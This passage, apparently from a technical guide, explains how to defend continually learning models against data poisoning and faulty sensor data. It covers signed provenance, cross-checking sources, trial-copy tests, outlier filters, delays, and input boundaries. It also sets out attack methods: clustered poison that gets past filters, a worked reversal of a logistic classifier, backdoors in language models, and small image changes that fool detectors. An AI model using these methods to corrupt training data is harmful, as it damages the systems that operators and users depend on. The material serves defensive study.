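The attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the size of the training data and the training method, and doesn't need to see any of the data. If the clean data uses the chosen direction a little, the poisoned example has to be unusually large to outweigh it, and the size that guarantees success grows with the amount of clean data. A limit on input size might stop this version of the attack. If the clean data doesn't use the direction at all, the required size doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. The proof for neural networks applies only to sufficiently wide ones, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect the example.

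Large networks have more spare capacity for such attacks to exploit. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that, in its formal model, a backdoor is possible exactly when the learner can memorise something irrelevant to its real task. A backdoored network learns "two classifiers in one", one for the real task and one for the backdoor, and more clean data for the first doesn't necessarily weaken the second. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents worked on language models of very different sizes, although it doesn't prove that spare capacity was the cause.

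A guarantee for networks makes more sense as a number of poisoned examples than as a share of the training data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes voting as the most popular strategy for getting such a guarantee. In one version, the operator splits the data into 100 parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the majority's answer. If 70 models give one answer and 30 another, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to produce a tie. Each poisoned example reaches only one model, so 19 of them can't change the result. Besides the cost of training 100 models, a continual learner has the problem that poisoned examples accumulate. An attacker who gets two examples a week into the training data reaches 20 in ten weeks, unless the operator finds and removes some or retrains without the older data.

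## Checking where data came from and whether it is sound

The harm bad data can do depends on how much of it reaches training, and a team can reduce that amount by checking data as it arrives. The natural first check is where an example came from, because this is easy enough to check for every example. The team can then check whether other sources agree with the example, what it does to a trial copy of the model, and how unusual it looks. Each check tests something different, so none is sufficient alone.

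### Signing data at the source

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording where data came from, protecting the data with hashes and digital signatures, and keeping a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. For a camera that supplies training images, these measures could work as follows.

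1. The operator registers the camera. A chip inside it holds a secret number, called a private key, and the operator keeps the matching public key on a list of approved devices.
2. When the camera takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. The camera uses its private key to sign the hash, the time and a running picture number.
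4. The server recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the public key. The picture number reveals whether someone has resent an old image or held one back.
5. The server adds an entry to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link.

Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. The operator can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party.

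The NSA adds that anyone who revises data should sign the new version, and that the team should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, the team should abort the training and audit the database. A system that updates every few minutes therefore has to run these checks automatically. User feedback needs the same protection as other training data.

A continual learner's log should also record which examples each version of the model was trained on. If a technician finds that camera 12 has been faulty since 3 March, the team can then look up every picture it has taken since that date and roll back to the last version that was not trained on any of them.

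### What a valid signature leaves out

A valid signature shows that an approved device's key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is a fair record of the world. If someone holds a printed photograph in front of the lens, the camera will still produce a valid signature. It will also sign smeared pictures taken through a muddy lens, and malicious software inside the camera can alter an image before it is signed.

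NSA acknowledges in its advice on content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, that they give context but can't establish whether the content is "true". Agencies from eight countries revised a related guide in March 2026. The edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, still refers readers to the 2025 document. It warns that hashes and signatures cover only changes made after publication, so a supplier's file can be contaminated and still match its hash. The guide therefore also recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have scanned it.

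Checking people's identities has the same limit. A login shows which account sent a rating, but not whether the rating is honest. The hostile voter in the language model experiments would have passed any identity check.

Hash checks can also reject good data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) compared a collection of web images from 2018 with a 2023 download. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of them. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates such edits, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. A team that controls its own sensors can avoid most of this problem by computing the hash at capture and storing every resized copy as a new, signed entry.

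### Comparing independent sources

A second sensor can reveal a fault that a signature can't. If two thermometers disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong, but not which one to believe. If three thermometers read 20.1, 20.3 and 27.0 degrees, the operator can use the middle value and keep the third thermometer's data out of training until someone inspects that thermometer.

Sensors used to check each other must fail for different reasons. If two cameras each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If half of those failures come from mud that covers both lenses, both fail at once about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Two cameras on the same side of a drone are therefore a weaker check than a camera and a radar.

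When there is no second sensor to compare against, a system can check readings against the laws of physics. A drone that reports a speed of 15 metres per second for ten seconds should have moved about 150 metres. This kind of check also catches ordinary software errors, such as a supplier's switch from miles to kilometres, an example from NSA's guidance. All the distances would rise by a factor of 1.6 while the journey times stayed the same.

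Slow errors are harder to catch. A thermometer that drifts by 0.01 degrees a day never makes an impossible jump, but after a year it is off by 3.65 degrees. Comparing it with a recently calibrated instrument would reveal the error. Some disagreements come from rare but real events that the model may badly need to learn, so the team should hold conflicting data for review rather than delete it automatically.

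For data from the web, the NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to contaminate many sites. But websites copy one another, so the number of separate owners matters more than the number of pages.

Labels also need checking by someone who doesn't work for the supplier and can't see the supplier's answers. Checking a random sample is affordable and catches widespread errors. If 2% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But if an attacker has planted 250 bad labels among a million, a sample of 150 has less than a 4% chance of including one.

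A second opinion on the label doesn't help if the label is correct and the attacker has altered the image. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. A second doctor would also miss the feedback loops described earlier, because the recorded outcomes are true.

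### Training a trial copy

Some contamination shows up only in its effect on a model. A team can train one copy of the model with the new data and one without it, then compare them on the trusted reference set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call this "reject on negative impact".

"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" describes an attacker who sent spam containing an entire dictionary. After the filter trained on these messages as spam, it treated ordinary words as suspicious and blocked legitimate mail. The filter became useless even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

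To test a new email, Nelson and colleagues trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and tried both versions on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different messages and averaged the results. Every dictionary email made the filter lose at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test set, while ordinary spam made it lose at most 4.4. A cutoff between those figures caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the trial.

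The method failed against a narrower attack. A dishonest contractor might send spam full of a competitor's name and products, so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid when it arrives. The test messages contain nothing like that bid, so the attack emails seem no more harmful than other spam.

The same thing could happen to a drone company whose model judges whether a landing site is clear. Suppose its reference set has 200 daytime photographs, and the copy of the model trained without the new data gets 190 right. Clean batches usually change that score by no more than three photographs, so the company rejects any batch that lowers it by more than five.

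- **Batch A** has many wrong labels. The copy trained on it gets 176 right, a loss of 14, and the company rejects the batch.
- **Batch B** has good daytime pictures and 40 night pictures of people on landing sites, all labelled "clear". The copy trained on it gets 191 right, and the batch passes.

Batch B has nevertheless done serious damage. On 50 night pictures of occupied sites, the copy without it would spot the people in 45, and the copy with it in only 20. If the reference set included those 50 pictures, the batch would lower the total score from 235 to 211 and the company would reject it. If the set included only five of them, the batch would lower the total by one or two, which is within the normal variation. The company therefore needs a separate score for each condition that matters, based on enough pictures to reveal a real drop.

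Testing individual examples is also difficult in large training sets. One email matters in a training set of 20, but the effect of one example among a million is too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. Larger systems have to test whole batches or, preferably, everything from one source, since a contributor's examples may do harm only in combination. Some attacks would still pass these tests because the harm comes later. Poisoned replay, for example, leaves accuracy normal until the next task begins.

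The reference set must itself be current and clean. If it describes only past conditions, the test will reject data about a genuine change. If it is contaminated, the test can fail. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five other defences that rely on a supposedly clean set all failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. For one of those defences, a single poisoned image among 100 made the detector perform worse than random guessing.

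### Removing outliers

An outlier filter scores each example by how much it differs from the rest of the data and discards the most unusual. It is popular because it needs no trusted examples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each set to discard 5% of every class. The filters scored examples by distance from the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, distance from the nearest neighbours, poor fit to a trained model, and departure from the main patterns in the data.

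Older attacks, which were not designed to get past filters, all failed. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

An attacker can evade some filters by placing poisoned points close together. Suppose a filter discards any point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is more than one unit away. A lone poisoned point eight units from the normal data is discarded, but six in a tight cluster all pass because each has five close neighbours. A cluster can also get past a filter that discards points the model fits poorly, because fitting a group reduces the total training error more than fitting a single odd point.

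Clustering doesn't get poisoned points past a filter based on the class average, because 3% of the data can't move that average far. Koh and colleagues instead calculate which points do the most damage while staying just inside this filter's limit. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most outsiders would know. The models are simple linear classifiers, so the error rates may not carry over to large networks.

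Koh and colleagues note that outlier filters suit faults that affect examples independently, such as random noise. But many sensor faults aren't independent. A smeared lens can produce thousands of similar frames in one flight, which sit as close together as poisoned examples that an attacker has clustered deliberately. A filter that compares each frame with its neighbours may therefore accept them all.

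### What newer filters achieve

Filters for language model data have done badly in recent tests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that discarding the half of the data that the model fitted worst removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as discarding half at random. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones, and most configurations found none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

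Defenders may be unable to filter out an attack even if they know how it works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of poisoned data survived 11 defences, including rewriting every example. They recommend also testing the trained model. In their main experiments, all the training data was poisoned, a far larger share than most outsiders could supply.

Results for sound and images are better. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never removed more than 8% of the good data. But in one test, removing 99% of the poison still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate.

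The SAGE filter needs examples that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned, but only 22 of them in the main tests. These were two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar a new image $i$ is to each confirmed image $j$, and the filter computes a score:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

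Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. The filter discards images that score 0.5 or above, so it discards only those that resemble the known poisons much more closely than the clean examples.

SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisons in attacks aimed at one chosen image, while discarding 1.5 to 2% of the data. These attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15 to 100% without a defence. Backdoors were harder to stop and still worked 13 to 46% of the time, down from 90 to 94%. Choosing the clean examples at random, without balancing the classes, made the filter discard roughly 1,500 to 2,200 good images instead of about 200.

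SAGE can be used only after someone has found two poisoned examples. It therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators have confirmed a few bad examples and need to find the rest in the log. It helps much less against a new kind of attack.

### Holding data back

The team can also hold other data for a week or two before training on it, as suggested earlier for user ratings. During that time, a technician may find a scratched lens or a laboratory may correct its results, and the team can then remove the affected examples.

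Twice a month, Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles, which many developers use for training. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot, even if an editor soon removes it from the site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in this way if nothing else intervened. Defenders can make the attack harder by ensuring that a false edit has to survive longer than editors need to find it. The NSA recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing them until reviewers have checked recent edits.

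*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) gives each example a "birth date" and measures an attack by how long before training it began and how long it lasted. If a model trains only on data at least 14 days old, an attack that began last week can't have affected it yet. The operator's server has to set the dates, since a supplier could backdate them. The delay helps only if the operator notices the attack before the poisoned data is 14 days old.

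During the wait, the team also has to decide whether a change is drift or contamination. Maintenance records and a second sensor are better evidence than the speed of the change alone. NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but this is a weak guide because the first snow of winter is abrupt and an attacker can alter data gradually.

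Delaying training on new data means the model is always out of date. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a model learning to identify where photographs were taken from a stream of images. Accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late, with 128 images in each step. About half the loss came from the first ten steps of delay, while going from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 points. On a stream like this, even a short delay reduces accuracy considerably, but a team that already waits can extend the delay with fairly little further loss.

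Training on stored examples that resemble the newest inputs recovered much of the lost accuracy. This suits a cautious operator because the new inputs affect only which checked examples the model retrains on. An attacker could still influence which examples are selected, but couldn't add false labels.

In some settings, holding data back adds no delay because the labels take time anyway. Csaba and colleagues give the example of recovery after surgery, where doctors need several weeks of tests before they can label a case. The wait can also differ between routes. The hospital in the earlier inventory could hold reports from its "false alarm" button for a week but use calibrated sensor data sooner.

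### Which check catches what

The table shows what each check can reasonably be expected to catch. "Holding back" assumes that somebody investigates during the wait.

| Contamination | Origin | Agreement | Trial copy | Outlier removal | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File altered after signing | Yes | Sometimes | If the harm is large | If it looks unusual | Only with another check |
| Dirty or broken sensor | No | Yes, if another sensor is unaffected | If the reference set covers the condition | Isolated errors, but often not a long run | Yes, if maintenance finds the fault |
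| Staged scene | No | If another sensor or witness contradicts it | If it harms a tested case | Rarely | If someone reports it |
| Many wrong labels from a supplier | No, but it identifies the supplier | Yes, with a second labeller | Usually | Sometimes | If the supplier issues a correction |
| Outcomes changed by treatment | No | No | Not if the reference set has the same bias | No | No, unless staff record the treatment |
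| Dishonest ratings from many accounts | No, but it links ratings to accounts | If other users rated the same topic | If the reference set covers the topic | Rarely, if the ratings cluster | Yes, if the service bans the accounts in time |
| Subtle changes to correctly labelled images | Only if made after signing | Rarely | If the harm is broad and immediate | Sometimes, especially with known examples | If investigators find examples |
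| Backdoor or attack on an untested case | Only if made after signing | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | If someone discovers the attack |

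## Limiting which inputs the model may learn from

The checks described so far look for signs that something is wrong with the data. A distribution boundary works the other way round. It specifies in advance what the model may learn from, and everything else stays out of training until somebody approves it. Its mathematical form is the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every combination of input and label that the rule accepts:

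$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t) & \text{if } (x_t, y_t) \in \mathcal{F} \\ \theta_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who knows the rule will send only examples that pass it, so a boundary protects the model only as far as it limits what accepted examples can do. Wang and colleagues work out this limit for logistic regression, a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Their attacker wants to turn the current model into a specific target model, such as one that reverses every answer.

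### Why some models are out of reach

If the two labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the update for an accepted example is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \frac{y_t x_t}{1 + e^{\,y_t\, \theta_t \cdot x_t}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so it affects only how far the weights move. They move in the direction $yx$, which we call the example's push. The push is $x$ if the label is $+1$ and $-x$ if the label is $-1$. After any number of examples, the weights' total movement is a sum of pushes, each multiplied by a positive number.

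If all the pushes that the boundary allows lie on one side of a line through the origin, no sum of them can move the model towards the other side, however many examples the attacker sends. Clean examples pass through the same boundary, so they can't move the model there either. In general, a target is unreachable if the allowed pushes fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that never meets the ray from the origin in the direction the attacker needs, because a sum of pushes points the same way as their weighted average, and a weighted average of points in a convex region stays inside it.

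The attacker can reach the target quickly if the allowed pushes include a short line segment from the origin in the right direction. The attacker can then choose the size of each step, and each step closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

Some boundaries fall between these cases, allowing pushes in the right direction but no small ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a model that has a single weight of 0.5, a learning rate of 1, and an attacker who wants the weight to be 1. If the attacker can send any input up to size 10, one input of about 1.63 is enough. If every input must have size exactly 10, the attacker needs at least 8 inputs, and at size 20, at least 551. Larger inputs work more slowly here because the model is already confident about them and learns little from each. If every input must have size 2.5, the first raises the weight to 1.06 and later ones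 only increase it, so the weight never equals exactly 1, though 1.06 would be close enough for most attackers.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has two features. The average input is $(2, 0)$ in the positive class and $(-2, 0)$ in the negative class. The model's weights are $(1, 0)$, so it uses only the first feature and classifies both averages correctly. The attacker wants weights of $(-1, 0)$, which would reverse every answer.

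The boundary accepts an example if it lies within a fixed radius of the average for its label. The mirror image of the circle for negative examples is the same as the circle for positive examples, so the allowed pushes fill a single circle around $(2, 0)$.

With a radius of 1.5, the first coordinate of every push is between 0.5 and 3.5. Every accepted example increases the first weight, so it can never fall from 1 to $-1$.

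With a radius of 2.5, the circle extends past the origin to $(-0.5, 0)$. The attacker can send that input with a positive label, and each copy lowers the first weight slightly. At a learning rate of 0.1, a little over 80 copies in a row reverse the model. This attack becomes possible once the radius exceeds 2, where the circle first touches the origin.

A radius of 1.5 doesn't prevent every kind of damage. Suppose the attacker wants weights of $(2, 1)$, which requires moving the weights in the direction $(1, 1)$. The input $(1, 1)$ is about 1.41 from the positive average, so the boundary accepts it, and just under 100 copies with a positive label move the weights to the attacker's target. The new model still classifies everything inside the boundary correctly. But an unusual positive input at $(0.4, -1.5)$, which the old model classified correctly, now gets a total of $-0.7$ and a negative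 label. A test set drawn only from inside the boundary would miss this error, so the test set should cover every condition in which the model will be used, including those it isn't allowed to learn from.

### Four rules

Wang and colleagues compare four rules. The simplest caps the size of the input. The updates this allows fill a circle around the origin, so the attacker can move the model a small step in any direction and can always reach the target quickly. Halving an already small cap roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, but it also discards clean data.

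The second rule is the distance from the class average, as in the worked example. The third is the slab rule, which measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. It accepts an example if

$$\left| (\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot (x - \mu_y) \right| \le \tau$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average for the example's label and $\tau$ is the threshold. In two dimensions this region is a strip. Wang and colleagues combine both rules with a cap on input size, and calculate the averages from clean data that the attacker can't change.

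Under the fourth rule, the attacker supplies the input but an independent annotator labels it. If the annotator's labels are correct and follow a straight dividing line, every push agrees with that line and none can reverse it. The attacker can still choose inputs that exaggerate an irrelevant feature. In the worked example, $(0.1, 5)$ is correctly labeled positive, but it pushes the second weight 50 times as hard as the first.

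| Rule | The attacker succeeds quickly if | No attacker can succeed if | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on input size | Always | Never | Allows reversal |
| Distance from class average | The radius is greater than the distance from the origin to the nearer average | Both averages push away from the target, and the radius is too small for any accepted example to push towards it | A radius of 1.5 blocks reversal and 2.5 allows it |
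| Slab | Either class's strip contains the origin | Neither strip contains the origin, and the attacker needs to move the model against the line between the averages | A half-width of 1.5 blocks reversal but allows more sideways distortion than the circle |
| Independent labelling | The labels allow small pushes towards the target | The labelled pushes fit in a convex region that misses the target's direction | Correct labels block reversal but allow $(2, 1)$ |

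A small input near the origin can push the model in any direction. Wang and colleagues centre their data, so the origin is the average of all the data and, when the classes are balanced, lies midway between them. A safe boundary therefore has to exclude inputs that could belong to either class, which are often the most useful ones for training.

### Results on real data

In the first set of experiments, the attacker saw the whole clean stream and added 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end to try to reverse the model. Wang and colleagues tested tumour measurements, film reviews, handwritten ones and sevens, and pictures of bags and sandals. They varied each threshold from keeping only 10% of the clean data to keeping all of it.

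The slab rule was the strongest and the size cap the weakest. On most datasets, the slab rule still prevented the reversal when it was loose enough to keep 70 to 80% of the clean data. Raising the learning rate helped the attacker where the theory predicted a quick attack, but not where it predicted that no attack was possible. A suitable boundary on the inputs can make a target impossible to reach, while a low learning rate only delays the attack.

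The slab rule's advantage probably comes from the number of features. Suppose the class averages are again 2 units from the origin, but each input has 784 features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A typical clean input is then $0.2 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 5.6 units, from its class average. A circle around that average large enough to accept the input also contains the origin. But along the line between the averages, the same input is typically only 0.2 units from its class average, so a strip with a half-width of 1.5 keeps nearly all the clean data and still excludes the origin.

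The choice of target also favours the slab rule, because reversing a classifier means moving it along the line that the rule protects. The rule would constrain an attacker much less if they wanted to distort the model sideways from that line. Koh and colleagues got their attacks past a slab filter, but they wanted to raise the error rate by any means, and their filter kept 95% of the data. They fitted the filter to contaminated data, but this seems to have made little difference, because attacks they designed against filters fitted only to clean data were nearly as effective.

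Limiting the variety of accepted examples wouldn't help much either. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a classifier like this one trained on a whole dataset at once, an attacker who can produce a model using many poisoned points inside a fixed convex boundary can produce the same model using copies of only two distinct points, one in each class. The attacker can easily evade a rule against exact duplicates by adding a little noise to each copy.

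In Wang and colleagues' second set of experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the stream, at positions it couldn't choose, to make the model commit errors throughout. The slab rule again did best. The error rate was usually lowest when the boundary kept 70 or 90% of the clean data. Tighter boundaries discarded too many good examples, and looser ones let the poisoned examples degrade the model too quickly.

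The difficulty of the task also mattered. The tumour data has only nine features, and clean examples quickly repaired the damage. On the film reviews, a weak boundary let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. In theory, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples if the data has one feature and every clean example uses it. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example uses only one, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, because each poisoned example damages 1,000 weights at once and each clean example repairs only one.

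Clean data would also protect the model in the worked example. Even with the unsafe radius of 2.5, the first weight would rise to about 1.9 if nine in ten examples were clean ones at the class averages and the tenth was the attacker's $(-0.5, 0)$. This is another reason to limit how many examples one source can supply in a row.

### Boundaries for images

These results depend on the simple form of the logistic update, and Wang and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. For images, distance between raw pixels is also a poor measure of whether an input belongs in training, because moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel but not what the picture shows. Engineers instead use a neural network's features, the numbers it calculates internally before giving an answer. Because training determines how the network calculates these features, the boundary is then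 partly learned.

One way to use the features is to measure how far a new image lies from the average for its class, or from its nearest neighbours in the reference data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a difference of 3 counts for more in a feature that varies little than in one that varies widely.

Another is reconstruction error, which Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, in *incDFM*, use to find new kinds of images in a stream. Their method finds the few combinations of features that account for most of the variation within a class, describes each new image using only those combinations, and tries to rebuild its full features $u$ from the description. If $T$ produces the short description and $T^{\dagger}$ rebuilds the features, the score is

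$$\text{error}(u) = \lVert u - T^{\dagger} T u \rVert$$

Suppose two features are always equal in normal images, so one number describes both. An image with features $(3, 3)$ has no reconstruction error. An image with features $(3, -1)$ is reconstructed as $(1, 1)$, the nearest point with equal features, and has an error of about 2.8. But $(300, 300)$ also has no error, even though it is far from any normal image, so a boundary based on reconstruction should also limit that distance.

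A score like either of these, combined with a threshold, is an out-of-distribution detector. Most such detectors test only the input, whereas a feasible set also covers the label. An ordinary picture of a cat labelled "dog" would pass an input-only detector. For training data, the team should therefore compare each image with reference images of its labelled class.

### How well detectors work during continual learning

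In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested more than 450 combinations of detectors and continual learning methods on CIFAR-100. The model learned the classes in successive groups, and the detector had to distinguish classes the model had already seen from those still to come. The most reliable detectors were simple ones that use only the model's outputs, for example by treating low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Detectors based on distances between features often did much worse, because each round of training changes the features they measure.

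Even the reliable detectors made many mistakes. With ten groups of classes, a confidence-based detector had an AUROC of 0.74 for telling new classes from known ones when the model retrained on all its past data. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.66 with six leading continual learning methods. Training the model to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images raised the AUROC to 0.72 for two of the methods, but cut the average accuracy of another from 58% to 25%.

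*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector that needs no stored images. It multiplies the classifier's confidence by the image's similarity to a learned summary of each past task. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 40% to 68% of images from unknown classes, depending on the dataset and the number of tasks.

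These rates are poor for a training filter. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are of unknown classes, a detector at that threshold would let 40 to 68 of them through and reject about 495 good images. It can reduce unsuitable data, but somebody has to recover the good images it rejects.

Udayangani and colleagues also found that a standard version of their classifier had particular trouble telling older classes from unknown ones. A training filter with this bias would tend to reject new examples of old classes, the very examples that prevent forgetting. The team should therefore measure the rejection rate separately for old and new classes after every update.

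These benchmarks test whether a detector can recognise a new class, not whether it can recognise harmful data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. They recommend judging a safety monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. By the same reasoning, a team should judge a learning boundary by how a trial copy of the model behaves after training on the accepted data.

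### Evading a learned boundary

An attacker can adjust an unfamiliar image until a detector accepts it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested seven existing detectors against an attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the score. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, changes of at most 2 levels on the 255-level brightness scale led the detectors to accept 62 to 94% of unfamiliar images at the usual 95% threshold. Changes of up to 8 levels raised this to at least 99.5%.

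The attack also works in reverse, making familiar images look unfamiliar. Someone who can slightly alter good data could use this to keep a model from learning about a real change.

Stoica and colleagues propose a defence that makes 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median score, and gives a bonus to images whose scores are both high and stable. The best version accepted 51% of the altered images at the smaller strength and 82% at the larger one, which is a real improvement but still weak protection. The attacks in these tests targeted only the original score, so an attacker who designs the changes to fool the noisy copies as well might do better.

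Some poisoned images resemble clean ones even without such disguise. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that filters based on a radius in feature space rely on poison lying far from clean data, and that attackers can design poison that doesn't. A learned boundary is thus more useful against accidents and careless attackers than against an expert who can study it. Keeping the detector on a server that data suppliers can't access makes the expert's attack harder, but secrecy shouldn't be the main protection for either the detector or the model's weights.

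### Setting the boundary

A recycling plant might sort glass bottles by colour using a camera and a model that learns from new images every week. The team could limit which inputs the model may learn from as follows.

1. List the conditions the model should learn from, such as each bottle colour under each kind of lighting, and collect checked images of every one.
2. Divide these images into two parts. Fit the score on the first and choose the threshold using the second, because images used for fitting will look more familiar than new ones.
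3. Calculate features with a separate network that never changes. If the sorting model supplies the features, every update moves the boundary even though nobody has touched the threshold.
4. Score each image against the class that its label claims, and add simple rules that don't depend on a network, such as a permitted range of brightness and a list of approved cameras.
5. Try several thresholds, including ones that keep 70, 80 and 90% of the clean images. For each, train a copy of the model on the accepted data, with and without deliberate contamination, and compare the results under every condition.
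6. Record the chosen threshold as a fixed number. A rule that discards the strangest 5% of each batch would accept 95% of a batch in which every image is bad.
7. Send everything outside the boundary to quarantine, along with its score, source and date, while the model continues to sort those bottles as well as it can.

Clean data alone can't show how much bad data a threshold will accept. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, point out that the usual practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar data doesn't control how much unfamiliar data it accepts. On a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, detectors accepted 32% to 91% of unfamiliar images, depending on the detector and the images.

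Their remedy is human review after deployment. A person examines every rejected input and a small random share $p$ of the accepted ones. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same sampling scheme with a fixed score, while ASAT can also improve the score as reviewers find more unfamiliar inputs. Each unsuitable input in the random sample counts as $1/p$ inputs, to represent those nobody checked. The system then uses the loosest threshold for which

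$$\text{estimated share of unsuitable data accepted} + \text{safety margin} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest share the operator will tolerate.

Suppose reviewers at the recycling plant find 380 unsuitable images among the rejected ones. They also check 5% of the accepted images and find two unsuitable ones, which suggests there are about 40 among all the accepted images. The boundary has accepted roughly 40 of 420 unsuitable images, or 9.5%. If the limit is 5%, the threshold has to be tighter.

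An estimate based on two images is very uncertain, so the method adds a margin. The proven margin is so cautious that, with 100 possible thresholds and a 10% chance of failure, it takes about 25,000 confirmed unsuitable examples for the margin alone to fall below 5 percentage points. Until then, the strict version would send every input to a reviewer. A small team can still use the sampling scheme, but shouldn't claim the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the kind of unsuitable data doesn't change, and Yamada and colleagues report that the accepted share can temporarily exceed the limit when it does.

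Training data is easier to review than predictions, because a rejected image can stay out of training if nobody has time to examine it. The team can review a random sample of the quarantined images and weight the results in the same way. Reviewers will still miss subtle poison, as the professional annotators cited earlier did, so this procedure mainly measures visible faults.

### Rare but legitimate cases

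A tight boundary can exclude the examples the model most needs. Ferreira and colleagues note that training data underrepresents rare conditions, such as an overturned truck or pedestrians in winter clothes, who confuse a detector trained in summer. If the boundary rejects examples of pedestrians in winter clothes, the model never learns from them, so they still look unfamiliar the next winter and the boundary rejects them again.

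The overall acceptance rate can hide this problem. Suppose 50 of the plant's 10,000 reference images show very dark green bottles. A threshold that accepts 95% of all images rejects 500, which could include all 50 of these. The team should check the acceptance rate for each condition and set separate thresholds where necessary.

When reviewers find good images in quarantine, they can approve them individually for training without changing the boundary. This is safer for a few unusual cases. If the same kind of image keeps arriving, the team may want to widen the boundary so that future examples pass automatically.

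The safest way to widen the set of allowed inputs is to add a small region around the newly approved examples. In the worked example, the unusual positive input at $(0.4, -1.5)$ is about 2.2 units from the class average. A circle around the average large enough to include this input would also contain the origin, and an attacker could then reverse the model. A separate circle of radius 0.3 around the new input admits only examples whose first coordinate is at least 0.1, so reversal remains impossible.

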